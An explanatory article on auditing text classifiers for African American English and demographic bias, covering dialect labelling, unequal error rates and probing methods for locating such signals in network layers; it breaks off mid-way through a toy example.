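# Locating dialect and demographic signals inside classifiers for bias auditing

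## Classifiers, dialect labels and unequal errors

A text classifier sorts writing into categories. It might label a comment as toxic or harmless, or a short biography as a nurse's or a surgeon's. Most classifiers in use today are neural networks. A network trained to judge what a text says may also pick up information about who wrote it, or about the person it describes. Locating that information means finding out whether it is present in the network's internal computations, and at which stage. Fairness auditors look for it because race, gender and age are protected attributes, which are group properties that should not affect the decision. For example, platforms use toxicity classifiers to remove posts, and a classifier that reacts to the way many Black Americans write can cause posts to be removed because of their grammar.

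### Layers and representations

A neural classifier first splits a text into words or pieces of words and looks up a list of numbers for each. It then processes these numbers in stages called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, mixing in information from the surrounding words. The vector of numbers that a layer computes for an input is that layer's representation of the input. The smaller version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and the basis of many toxicity classifiers, has twelve such layers, each producing 768 numbers per word piece. A final decision layer turns the last representation into a probability for each category.

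Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, write this last step for their own tweet classifier as

p(class | x) ∝ exp(W h + b), with h = f(x)

where x is the tweet, f stands for all the layers below, and h is the last representation. W holds one row of weights per category and b one constant per category. To score "offensive", the decision layer multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in the "offensive" row and adds up the results. Any effect of dialect on the verdict therefore has to pass through h. Suppose some combination of the numbers in h runs high for tweets in a certain dialect. If the "offensive" row gives that combination more weight than the other rows do, every tweet in the dialect moves towards a flag, whatever its content. If all rows weight it equally, the information sits in h and changes nothing.

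Training adjusts the weights in every layer of a classifier until its outputs match the labels that human annotators gave to example texts. The classifier's main task is to predict the property they labelled, such as toxicity. Nobody specifies what information the intermediate layers should hold. To find out, researchers use a probe, a small second classifier trained to predict some other property from those layers' representations.

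### Dialect, group and mention

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own rules of grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black Americans. Its grammatical markers include *be* for something that happens regularly ("I be tripping"), known as habitual *be*, *gon* for the future and *done* for a completed action. Speakers can leave out a form of *to be* that Standard American English (SAE) requires, as in "She at the library studying". Online, spelling often follows pronunciation, as in *dey* for "they" and *iont* for "I don't". *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), the source of most of the dialect data in this field, cautions that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American.

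A bias audit can concern the dialect an author writes in, the group the author belongs to, or a group the text mentions. People often call all three "racial bias", but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Classifiers can wrongly flag a sentence for mentioning a group, whatever dialect it is written in. Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, used to score sentences such as "I am a gay man" as highly toxic because the word "gay" appeared so often in abusive training examples. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) describe this as background to their work on dialect in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that both the filters that clean training data and the guardrail models that screen chatbots over-flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. In *Same Sentence,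 Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some groups. When the wording was the same across groups, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

A system can even respond in opposite ways to a user's stated identity and to their dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) sent requests to two chat models. In some requests the user stated "I'm Black Male", and in others the instruction was written in AAE. The statement made the models refuse more often, while the AAE wording reduced refusals to nearly zero. The study tested chatbots, not classifiers, and its AAE came from a single rewritten instruction.

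### Where dialect labels come from

Tweets aren't labeled by dialect, and users seldom state their race in them, so Blodgett and colleagues inferred dialect from geography. They took 59.2 million American tweets with coordinates, posted in 2013 by 2.8 million users. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. Then, for each user, they averaged the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user had tweeted from.

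They then fitted a statistical model with four "topics", one per demographic category, each a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Every tweet gets its own mixture of the four topics. The mixture starts from the demographic shares of the author's neighbourhood (formally, the model draws it from a Dirichlet distribution centred on them) and shifts according to the tweet's words. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore score low on AAE if its words are typical of other places, and the same author can score high in one tweet and low in the next. Later studies usually count a tweet or a user as AAE when the share of the African American topic is at least 80%.

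Across many tweets, the labels track known features of AAE. Of 31 respellings that linguists had already tied to AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely under the African American topic as under the others, and habitual *be* was about twelve times as common in the tweets of AAE-labelled users as in those of white-labelled users. The labels are less reliable for single tweets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives examples from a sample chosen for high confidence, in which the one-word tweet "Smh" ("shaking my head") is labelled AAE at 0.90 and a cheer for the University of Alabama's football team is labelled white-aligned at 0.975. The label is an even weaker proxy for race. Among Twitter users who had reported their race in a survey, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between a tweet's AAE score and its author being African American. Because the label derives from the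 words of the tweet, a probe can sometimes predict it just by detecting those words.

### Measuring unequal errors

Suppose a classifier screens 100 posts in each of two dialects, and that someone knows which posts are really harmful. The numbers are invented.

| Dialect | Harmless posts | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts | Harmful posts flagged | All posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
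| AAE | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 6 (60%) | 24 of 100 |
| SAE | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 16 (80%) | 24 of 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. It is 20% for AAE and 10% for SAE, a gap of 10 percentage points. The true positive rate is the share of harmful posts that the classifier catches. It is 20 points lower for AAE, which also disadvantages AAE speakers if the targets of that abuse belong to the same community. Demographic parity requires only that the classifier flag both groups' posts equally often. It flags 24% of each, so an auditor who checked only parity would find no bias. Conversely, an accurate classifier will violate parity if one set of posts actually contains more abuse.

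Auditors still use demographic parity because it needs only the classifier's output and a group label. Measuring either error rate also requires someone to decide which posts are harmful.

Reporting only false positives can be misleading. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated on that measure. A system that flags almost nothing in a language produces few false positives but also misses the abuse.

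### The 2019 studies

Two papers from 2019 drew attention to dialect bias in toxicity detection. In one, Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse and that many researchers used for training. In both, tweets with more African American English (AAE) had more toxic labels. The correlation with AAE was 0.42 for "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.35 for "abusive" in the larger. Sap and colleagues then trained a neural classifier on each set. Among tweets in the smaller set that annotators had not marked as offensive, the classifier labelled 46.3% of the AAE tweets "offensive", against 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. On the larger set, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned ones. Sap and colleagues call this a violation of equality of opportunity, the principle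 that people who deserve the good outcome (here, not having their tweets flagged) should get it equally often in every group.

Overall accuracy on the smaller set was higher for AAE, at 94.3% versus 87.5%. That accuracy and the false positive rate imply that at most about one in eight AAE test tweets lacked the "offensive" label, so a classifier can score well on them by calling nearly all of them offensive.

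Those labels may themselves be biased. Sap and colleagues asked a new group of crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes". AAE tweets averaged 0.55, but the average fell to 0.44 when the instructions stated the tweet's likely dialect. If annotators normally over-label AAE tweets as offensive, some of the classifier's wrong flags are counted as correct, and the measured gap probably understates the real one.

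The classifiers showed a similar pattern on new tweets, labelling AAE tweets offensive or abusive more than twice as often as white-aligned ones. One classifier also labelled tweets by self-reported African Americans offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white users. These differences in flagging rates are evidence of bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, an assumption the team states.

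Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five abuse datasets and applied all five to tweets by users whose language was predominantly black-aligned or white-aligned. This in effect tested demographic parity. Ten of the eleven comparisons showed a significant difference, and in nine of those the classifier flagged black-aligned tweets more often. In the most extreme case, a classifier labeled 17% of black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned tweets.

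Davidson and colleagues tested whether the disparity arose because black-aligned tweets contained more words that annotators had marked as abusive, by comparing only tweets that shared a keyword. Among tweets with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, most gaps narrowed, and two classifiers labeled black-aligned tweets as hate speech slightly less often than white-aligned ones. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, one classifier still labeled black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. Vocabulary therefore accounts for part of the disparity, but it is hard to say how much, because the words that led Blodgett's model to label a user as black-aligned may also mark abuse in the training data.

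*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes sampling from annotation as sources of bias in the data. Abuse is rare on social media, so dataset builders search for it by keyword, which also collects posts from communities that use those words harmlessly. Annotators unfamiliar with these communities then mislabel the posts. A classifier trained on this data associates the words themselves with toxicity.

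### Audits since

The gap was still there seven years later, when Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) scored pairs of sentences with the same meaning in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity model, gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.03 out of 1 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.76. A version of Detoxify built to reduce bias gave them 0.02 and 0.53. Neither sentence contains a slur or insult, so offensive vocabulary cannot explain the difference.

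Ghimire ran toxic-bert, a widely used BERT classifier trained on the Jigsaw collection of online comments, over 10,000 AAE and 10,000 SAE tweets. The mean toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE, and the mean "identity hate" score was 0.046 for AAE and 0.005 for SAE. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05 for toxicity, so a minority of high-scoring tweets accounts for most of the AAE mean. The classifier flagged AAE tweets more often at every threshold Ghimire set, except at the extremes. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and so reports this as a difference in false positive rates. Without that assumption, it is a difference in how often tweets are flagged, which is a failure of demographic parity. The rough dialect labels also add some noise.

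The problem extends beyond toxicity classifiers to systems that detect emotions in text. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that one such system, SpanEmo, wrongly detected an emotion in 25% of cases when a text had few AAE features and in 60% when it had many. Two others, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, missed joy in AAE texts 3.5 to 4 times as often as in general American English.

Large language models now do much of the work of moderation, and auditors can vary the signal directly when testing them. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) marked each of 3,000 posts with a speaker's ethnicity in two ways, by stating it ("The Indian person said, ...") or by rewriting the post in a dialect. They then counted how often a model's verdict, hateful or not, flipped. For GPT-4-turbo, stating that the speaker was African American flipped 2.3% of verdicts and rewriting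 in AAE flipped 8.5%. For the larger of two Llama 3 models, the figures were 3.7% and 10.1%. For the smaller one, the statement flipped more verdicts (24.0%) than the dialect did (14.4%). In the published version, which covers a changed set of models, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) again conclude that dialect flips more verdicts than stated identity does, and that larger models' verdicts flip less often.

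A flipped verdict is not necessarily an error, and many flipped from hateful to harmless. Rewriting posts in British dialect flipped more of GPT-4-turbo's verdicts than rewriting them in AAE did. A language model did the rewriting and sometimes changed the content. Its "British" version of a post about wanting to shoot children was a complaint about youngsters who needed a bashing, and the verdict changed to not hateful. More telling, posts that a model had first judged harmless were more likely to be judged hateful when rewritten in AAE or Jamaican dialect than in the other three dialects.

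The most recent audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), examines one narrow part of in-group language, reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang note that Google is retiring Perspective API and that platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. They gave eight such models 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the affected communities had judged to be reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with those judgements ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and for the n-word it was below zero for nearly every model. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly all the derogatory ones, which suggests that it reacts to little besides the slur. Its makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so free-standing posts are a hard test for it. Still, these results give no evidence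 that newer moderation systems have overcome the problem.

### What outputs leave open

These audits all count a classifier's outputs, and very different internal mechanisms can produce the same counts. Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression on words and short phrases. This method has no hidden layers that could represent dialect in general, so their classifiers disadvantaged AAE through the weights of individual words and phrases. A BERT classifier with an identical gap may work the same way, or one of its layers may combine spelling, grammar and vocabulary into a single dialect signal that raises the toxicity score. It may also split unfamiliar spellings into odd fragments, process the message poorly as a result, and give it a high score. The remedy is better labels for particular words in the first case, removal of the dialect signal in the second, and more AAE training text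 in the third. Davidson and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not examine why their classifiers made the decisions they did.

Probing looks inside for the route. The argument from a probe to a finding of bias usually runs like this:

1. A probe predicts the author's dialect from a layer's representations.
2. So the layer encodes dialect.
3. So the classifier uses dialect in its decisions.
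4. So the classifier treats speakers of different dialects unequally.

Each inference in that list needs its own evidence. The probe may have detected the topic of the posts rather than their dialect, and higher layers may not use what a lower layer encodes. Showing that a classifier uses dialect doesn't establish unfair treatment either, since it might use dialect to the speakers' benefit. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew it was in AAE.

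## How a probe measures what a layer encodes

Before asking whether a classifier uses dialect, a researcher has to show that one of its layers encodes dialect. To do this, the researcher uses a probe and then rules out other explanations for the probe's success.

### The procedure

Suppose an auditor has a toxicity classifier and 10,000 tweets labelled AAE or SAE, and wants to know whether the classifier's sixth layer encodes dialect.

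1. The auditor freezes the classifier. Its weights no longer change, so training the probe can't alter the representations.
2. The auditor runs every tweet through the classifier and saves the sixth layer's output. In a BERT-style network this is one vector per word piece, so the auditor either averages the vectors or keeps only one, such as the first or the last.
3. The auditor sets some of the tweets aside and trains the probe on the rest. The probe receives only the vectors and the dialect labels, never the text.
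4. The auditor scores the probe on the tweets set aside, then repeats the process for the other layers.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. For a representation h, it computes

p(AAE | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w holds one weight for each number in h and b is a constant. If h were only two numbers long, say (2, −1), with weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability of AAE 0.82. Training picks the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. Some researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with hidden layers of its own, which can also detect patterns that no weighted sum captures.

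In the survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network under study. The score also depends on which vector the auditor saved. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict patients' recorded race from the vectors of a language model that summarises hospital records. They had trained the model to make race hard to predict from the vector at the last word piece, and a probe on that vector scored close to chance. Race remained much easier to predict from the average of all the vectors in the same layer.

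The standard definition of leakage comes from *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). A protected attribute has leaked if someone can train a classifier to predict it from the representations with better than chance accuracy, and it is "guarded" if nobody can. One successful probe is therefore enough to establish a leak, but a failed probe doesn't establish that the attribute is guarded, because a different probe might succeed. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that a negative result from a linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

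### Baselines

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what it could score with no information about the attribute. In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026), probes classified the representations of two language models into 26 varieties of Arabic with only 15% to 25% accuracy. This is still clear evidence of dialect information, because guessing among 26 equally common varieties would be right 3.8% of the time. But a probe that scores 90% on a collection in which 90% of the tweets are SAE may have learned nothing, because labelling every tweet SAE gives the same score, known as the majority baseline.

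When the groups differ in size, the auditor can either balance the data so that chance accuracy is 50% or report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random AAE tweet above a random SAE tweet. An uninformative probe has an AUC of 0.5 whatever the sizes of the groups.

Another baseline is a network of the same design with random weights. An untrained network still passes on a scrambled version of a tweet's words, from which a probe can often recover a good deal. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) demonstrated this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors. A linear probe predicting each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, was right for 97.2% of words on the first layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Judged by accuracy, training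 had added almost nothing to the second layer.

A dialect signal that is just as strong in an untrained network probably comes from the text rather than from anything the classifier learned. The layer still encodes it, though, and later layers could use it.

One control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a probe trained on the frequencies of three- to five-character sequences in the text, rather than on the network's activations. If these frequencies predicted dialect as well as the sixth layer's activations did, the auditor would have no evidence that the layer represents anything about dialect beyond spelling and vocabulary.

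### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may learn the task from its training data instead of relying on structure already in the representation. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. High accuracy would then reflect the probe's capacity to learn.

To measure this, they invented control tasks. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Run" might always get tag 7 and "dog" always tag 31. No language model could have learned these tags in training, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are some of their results for ELMo's first layer:

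| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. It also often mistakenly marked names that end in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" into a category that the representation may not contain. Dropout, a popular way of restraining neural networks by randomly switching off units during training, did little to help, but shrinking the hidden layer worked much better.

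Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0), possibly because the first layer is closer to the original words, which makes it easier for a probe to identify a word and assign its usual part of speech.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, still presents selectivity as the answer to over-capable probes and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives reason for caution. Its method, which extracts properties by prompting the language model, scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.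 The paper questions whether success on a control task is due entirely to the probe, since a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the representation distinguishes the words.

Dialect poses a more basic difficulty for control tasks. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it's less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. If an auditor gave every tweet a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new tweets. Accuracy on the control would always be about 50%, so selectivity would only measure how far the real probe was above chance.

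The random label has to be attached to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed the successive internal states of a language model working through a problem. The property of interest was more common in early states, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state was. One control gave all the states at a given position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. A dialect auditor could similarly give each author a random label, train a probe on some of each author's tweets, and test whether it predicts the label on the rest. If it does, the probe can recognise authors, and some of its apparent skill at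 detecting dialect may come from that.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed replacing accuracy with a measure of how hard it is for a probe to extract the labels from the representations. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. If the two share a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, and 3.3 bits when the probe is confidently wrong and p is 0.1.

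The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe. In the version known as the online code, the sender transmits a first block of labels at full price. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode a further block, and continue until the receiver has all the labels. For K categories and blocks that end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

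L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels gives to the correct labels of the next block.

This invented example uses 800 tweets, half of them AAE, and two layers. To keep the arithmetic simple, the probe gives the correct label the same probability for every tweet in a block.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Layer A: probability of correct label | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability of correct label | Layer B: bits |
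|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.8 | 32 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.9 | 30 | 0.6 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.9 | 61 | 0.9 | 61 |
| Total | | | 223 | | 408 |

By the last block the probes are equally good, but the probe on layer A needed far fewer examples to get there. An auditor who looked only at final performance would miss this difference. Without any probe, encoding 800 two-way labels takes 800 bits. Dividing this by the code length gives the compression, which is 3.6 for layer A and 2.0 for layer B. A layer with no information about dialect would have a compression of about 1, or less if the probe made confident mistakes.

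Compression, like accuracy, can be high because one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of the tweets were SAE, a code that used only that proportion and ignored the representations would need 0.47 bits per label, a compression of 2.1. Auditors should therefore balance the groups or compare the probe's code length with that of a code based only on the group proportions.

Voita and Titov tested the measure on Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's word vectors, below its first layer, an MLP scored 93.7% for parts of speech and 96.3% for random tags. By accuracy, the vectors encode random tags better than grammar. The online code was shorter for parts of speech (173,000 bits) than for random tags (302,000 bits), which is the sensible order. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe designs, and code length in none. Changing only the random seed could also reverse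 the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers, while their code lengths stayed well apart.

A second code, which explicitly counts the size of the probe instead of the data it needs, led to the same conclusions. If a probe can learn a property from few examples, a small probe can usually learn it too.

Still, neither correction settles how to interpret a probe's accuracy. For parts of speech, selectivity is higher for ELMo's second layer, but Voita and Titov's codes are shorter for the first. A short code also does not show what the probe has detected, since a tweet's topic may be as easy to learn as its dialect.

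### Leakage from tweet classifiers

Elazar and Goldberg used probes to test whether classifiers store demographic information that their tasks don't require. They chose two main tasks with no inherent link to race, gender or age. One was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, using its emojis as the label and deleting them from the text. The other was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, after deleting the mentions.

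The race data came from Blodgett's corpus, limited to AAE and SAE tweets above the usual 80% threshold, with the dialects standing in for Black and white authors. The gender and age data came from PAN16, a collection of tweets by 436 users whose details annotators had taken from sources such as LinkedIn profiles. Each dataset had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation. The four combinations of sentiment (positive or negative) and dialect (AAE or SAE) were equally common, so knowing a tweet's dialect did not help with the main task.

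The classifiers were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and update a single vector with each word. Elazar and Goldberg trained each classifier on its main task, froze it, and saved its final vector for each tweet. Their probe was an MLP with one hidden layer. For comparison, they trained a full network to predict each protected attribute directly.

| Main task | Protected attribute | Trained directly on the attribute (%) | Leakage, balanced data (%) | Leakage, unbalanced data (%) |
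|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Mention | Race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Mention | Age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 59.7 |

Chance accuracy is 50% throughout. On balanced data every attribute leaked, and race leaked most, though probes recovered it much less accurately than classifiers trained directly to predict it. Training did not reward the classifiers for storing dialect. They probably stored it because they had to process the words of the tweet, and people express the same sentiment in different words in the two dialects. A vector that summarises those words for one task therefore also keeps some information about dialect.

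In the unbalanced data, the two main-task labels were still equally common, but each was mostly paired with one group. In the gender version, for example, 80% of the tweets in one class were by men and 80% of those in the other were by women. Leakage of race from the sentiment classifier rose by nine points, while leakage of age barely changed. A classifier trained on such data can improve its main-task accuracy by encoding the attribute. Toxicity classifiers are usually in this position, because toxic labels were more common on AAE tweets in the datasets that Sap and colleagues examined.

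Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the probe on balanced data even when the classifier's own data was unbalanced, because the result would otherwise have been uninterpretable. For example, a classifier's representations might contain only its sentiment prediction, which is right 80% of the time, in a dataset where 80% of positive tweets are AAE and 80% of negative ones are SAE. A probe could learn to answer "AAE" whenever the sentiment prediction was positive. It would be right when the prediction was correct and the tweet was typical of its class (0.8 × 0.8), and when the prediction was wrong and the tweet was atypical (0.2 × 0.2), for a total of 68%. The auditor would report leakage 18 points above chance, even though the classifier had stored nothing about dialect beyond its sentiment prediction. In balanced data the sentiment prediction is unrelated to dialect, so the same probe's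 accuracy falls to 50%.

DeepMoji is a model trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis a tweet contained. Probes on its representations predicted race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%. The figure for race is slightly higher than the 83.9% from a network trained specifically to predict race. DeepMoji was trained without race labels, but its training data contained thousands of times as much text, which evidently made up for the lack of labels.

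### Replications with other networks

*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) used a linear probe on DeepMoji to predict race with 92.1% accuracy. This is more than seven points higher than Elazar and Goldberg's earlier result. Both studies used the same model and the same source of tweets, so the difference has to come from the sampling, the way of extracting the vectors, or the probe. Han and colleagues also trained a small sentiment classifier on top of DeepMoji, using data in which AAE tweets were mostly happy and SAE tweets mostly sad. A probe on the classifier's last hidden layer still predicted race with 85.6% accuracy.

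In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) replaced the LSTM with BERT. They compared BERT as Google released it with a version trained further on the main task. They report F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. Random guessing here gives an F1 of 50.

| Attribute and data | Main task | F1 before training on the task | F1 after |
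|---|---|---|---|
| Race, Blodgett's tweets | Sentiment | 74.3 | 81.7 |
| Gender, PAN16 tweets | Mention | 60.9 | 68.6 |
| Age, PAN16 tweets | Mention | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Gender, online biographies | Occupation | 99.2 | 62.3 |

Training on sentiment made race easier to predict, even with balanced data. The description length of the race labels also fell by 27%, so the change isn't an artefact of using F1. Race could be predicted with accuracy 31.2 points above chance from BERT, compared with 14.5 from the LSTM. However, more capable networks don't always leak more, and training on a task doesn't always add leakage. In the biographies, training on occupation removed most of the information about gender that a probe could find. Biographies usually contain "he" or "she", which the original BERT represents clearly and an occupation classifier can discard.

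### Testing the probes on new samples

These results all come from testing probes on data from the same collection as their training data. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* that this isn't enough, and distinguished three kinds of correlation that can make a probe succeed.

- Prevalent correlations hold in most contexts. Phrases such as "as a mother" indicate the author's gender almost anywhere.
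- Sample-specific correlations hold within one kind of text. The word "bling" may go with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films.
- Accidental correlations are coincidences in a finite dataset and have no connection with the attribute.

Only a prevalent correlation would make a deployed classifier treat a group differently wherever it was used. To find out which kind the probes relied on, Barrett and colleagues repeated the experiments on gender and age, using the mention classifier, and then applied the trained probes to other data. These are the accuracies for classifiers with no attempt to remove the attribute:

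| Test data | Age (%) | Gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets, authors not in the training data | 67.9 | 56.8 |
| New sample of tweets by 100 authors | not tested | 50.9 |
| Tweets from another public dataset | not tested | 51.6 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.4 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.3 |

Outside PAN16, the probes were barely better than guessing. The one notable exception was a probe for age on a classifier trained to hide age, which reached 55.1% on blogs. For gender, the 100-author sample is the most telling comparison because the team collected it in the same way as PAN16 and the probe still failed. The team also asked 28 people to guess the gender of each author from tweets that ten separate probes had all classified correctly and with confidence. The ratings for men and women did not differ significantly. The words that best explained the probes'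 predictions had no obvious connection with gender or age either.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage was restricted to one sample of data and so would not bias the classifier's decisions on new texts. The restriction to one sample is well supported for gender, but the evidence for age is weaker. The age probe did well on PAN16 authors who were not in its training data, which rules out simple memorisation of individuals, but there was no second Twitter sample to test it on. It failed on blogs, reviews and other social media, where people write differently. These results fit a sample-specific correlation better than an accident.

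A probe trained on tweets can fail on blogs either because the blogs' representations contain no information about age or because they contain it in a different form. A new probe trained on blogs would distinguish these explanations, but Barrett and colleagues didn't train one. The old probe's failure is still relevant to bias, because a classifier's decision layer is also fixed after training and can only carry a bias over to new data through patterns that persist there. The failure shows that one such pattern doesn't persist, but it doesn't rule out others. Barrett and colleagues say that their paper doesn't settle whether the data or other models trained on it are biased.

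### What survives for dialect

Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, the result that matters most for dialect. There are reasons to think it is more reliable than the results for gender and age. Blodgett's corpus, used for race, has 2.8 million authors, while PAN16, used for gender and age, has only 436, so the habits of a few prolific users can become a spurious sign of being over 35. Leakage was also highest for race, and it has appeared in an LSTM, DeepMoji and BERT, with both linear and nonlinear probes.

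But all these studies use the same corpus and labelling method, so they can't rule out a correlation specific to that sample. Some of the words that marked a tweet as AAE in 2013 may have been passing slang. More seriously, Blodgett's model derived the labels partly from the tweets' own words, and Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that this makes their race data an extreme case. Testing the probe on fresh tweets wouldn't help if the same model labelled them, because those labels would also depend partly on the tweets' words.

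The experiments show that networks trained to predict sentiment, mentions or emojis encode much of the difference in wording that Blodgett's model measures, even when that difference is useless for the task. They don't show that the networks encode the author's race, which correlates only weakly with the model's label. They also don't show whether the networks represent AAE as a dialect with its own grammar or only as a list of words common in certain neighbourhoods in 2013. To test that, researchers would need AAE texts labelled by some other source, such as the speakers themselves.

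## What it means to locate a signal in a layer

Once a probe has predicted dialect from one layer of a classifier, researchers usually repeat the test on the other layers to find out where the signal is. The statement that a classifier encodes dialect "in layer 9" can then mean three things:

- Layer 9 is the peak, the layer from which a probe predicts dialect most accurately.
- Layer 9 is the onset, the earliest layer from which a simple probe predicts dialect well.
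- Layer 9 has an effect, meaning that editing the dialect information there changes the classifier's output.

Most probing studies report the layer where a probe detects the dialect or demographic signal most accurately. An auditor who hopes to reduce bias by editing the network needs to know where the signal affects the classifier's output, which can be in a different layer.

### A toy network

In a hypothetical dialect of English, verbs take *-s* after plural subjects but not after singular ones, the reverse of the standard rule. Its speakers write "she walk" and "they walks". Half of all texts are in this dialect. In each dialect, half of the subjects are plural and half of the texts contain an insult. A toxicity classifier with four layers processes the texts as follows.

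1. Layer 1 holds four numbers, each 0 or 1. They record whether the verb ends in *-s*, whether the subject is plural, whether the subject stands right before the verb, and whether there is an insult.
2. Layer 2 keeps these numbers and adds an agreement number, which is 1 for the dialect's pattern and 0 for the standard one. It can work this out only for the 60% of texts in which the subject stands right before the verb. For the rest, the agreement number is 0.5.
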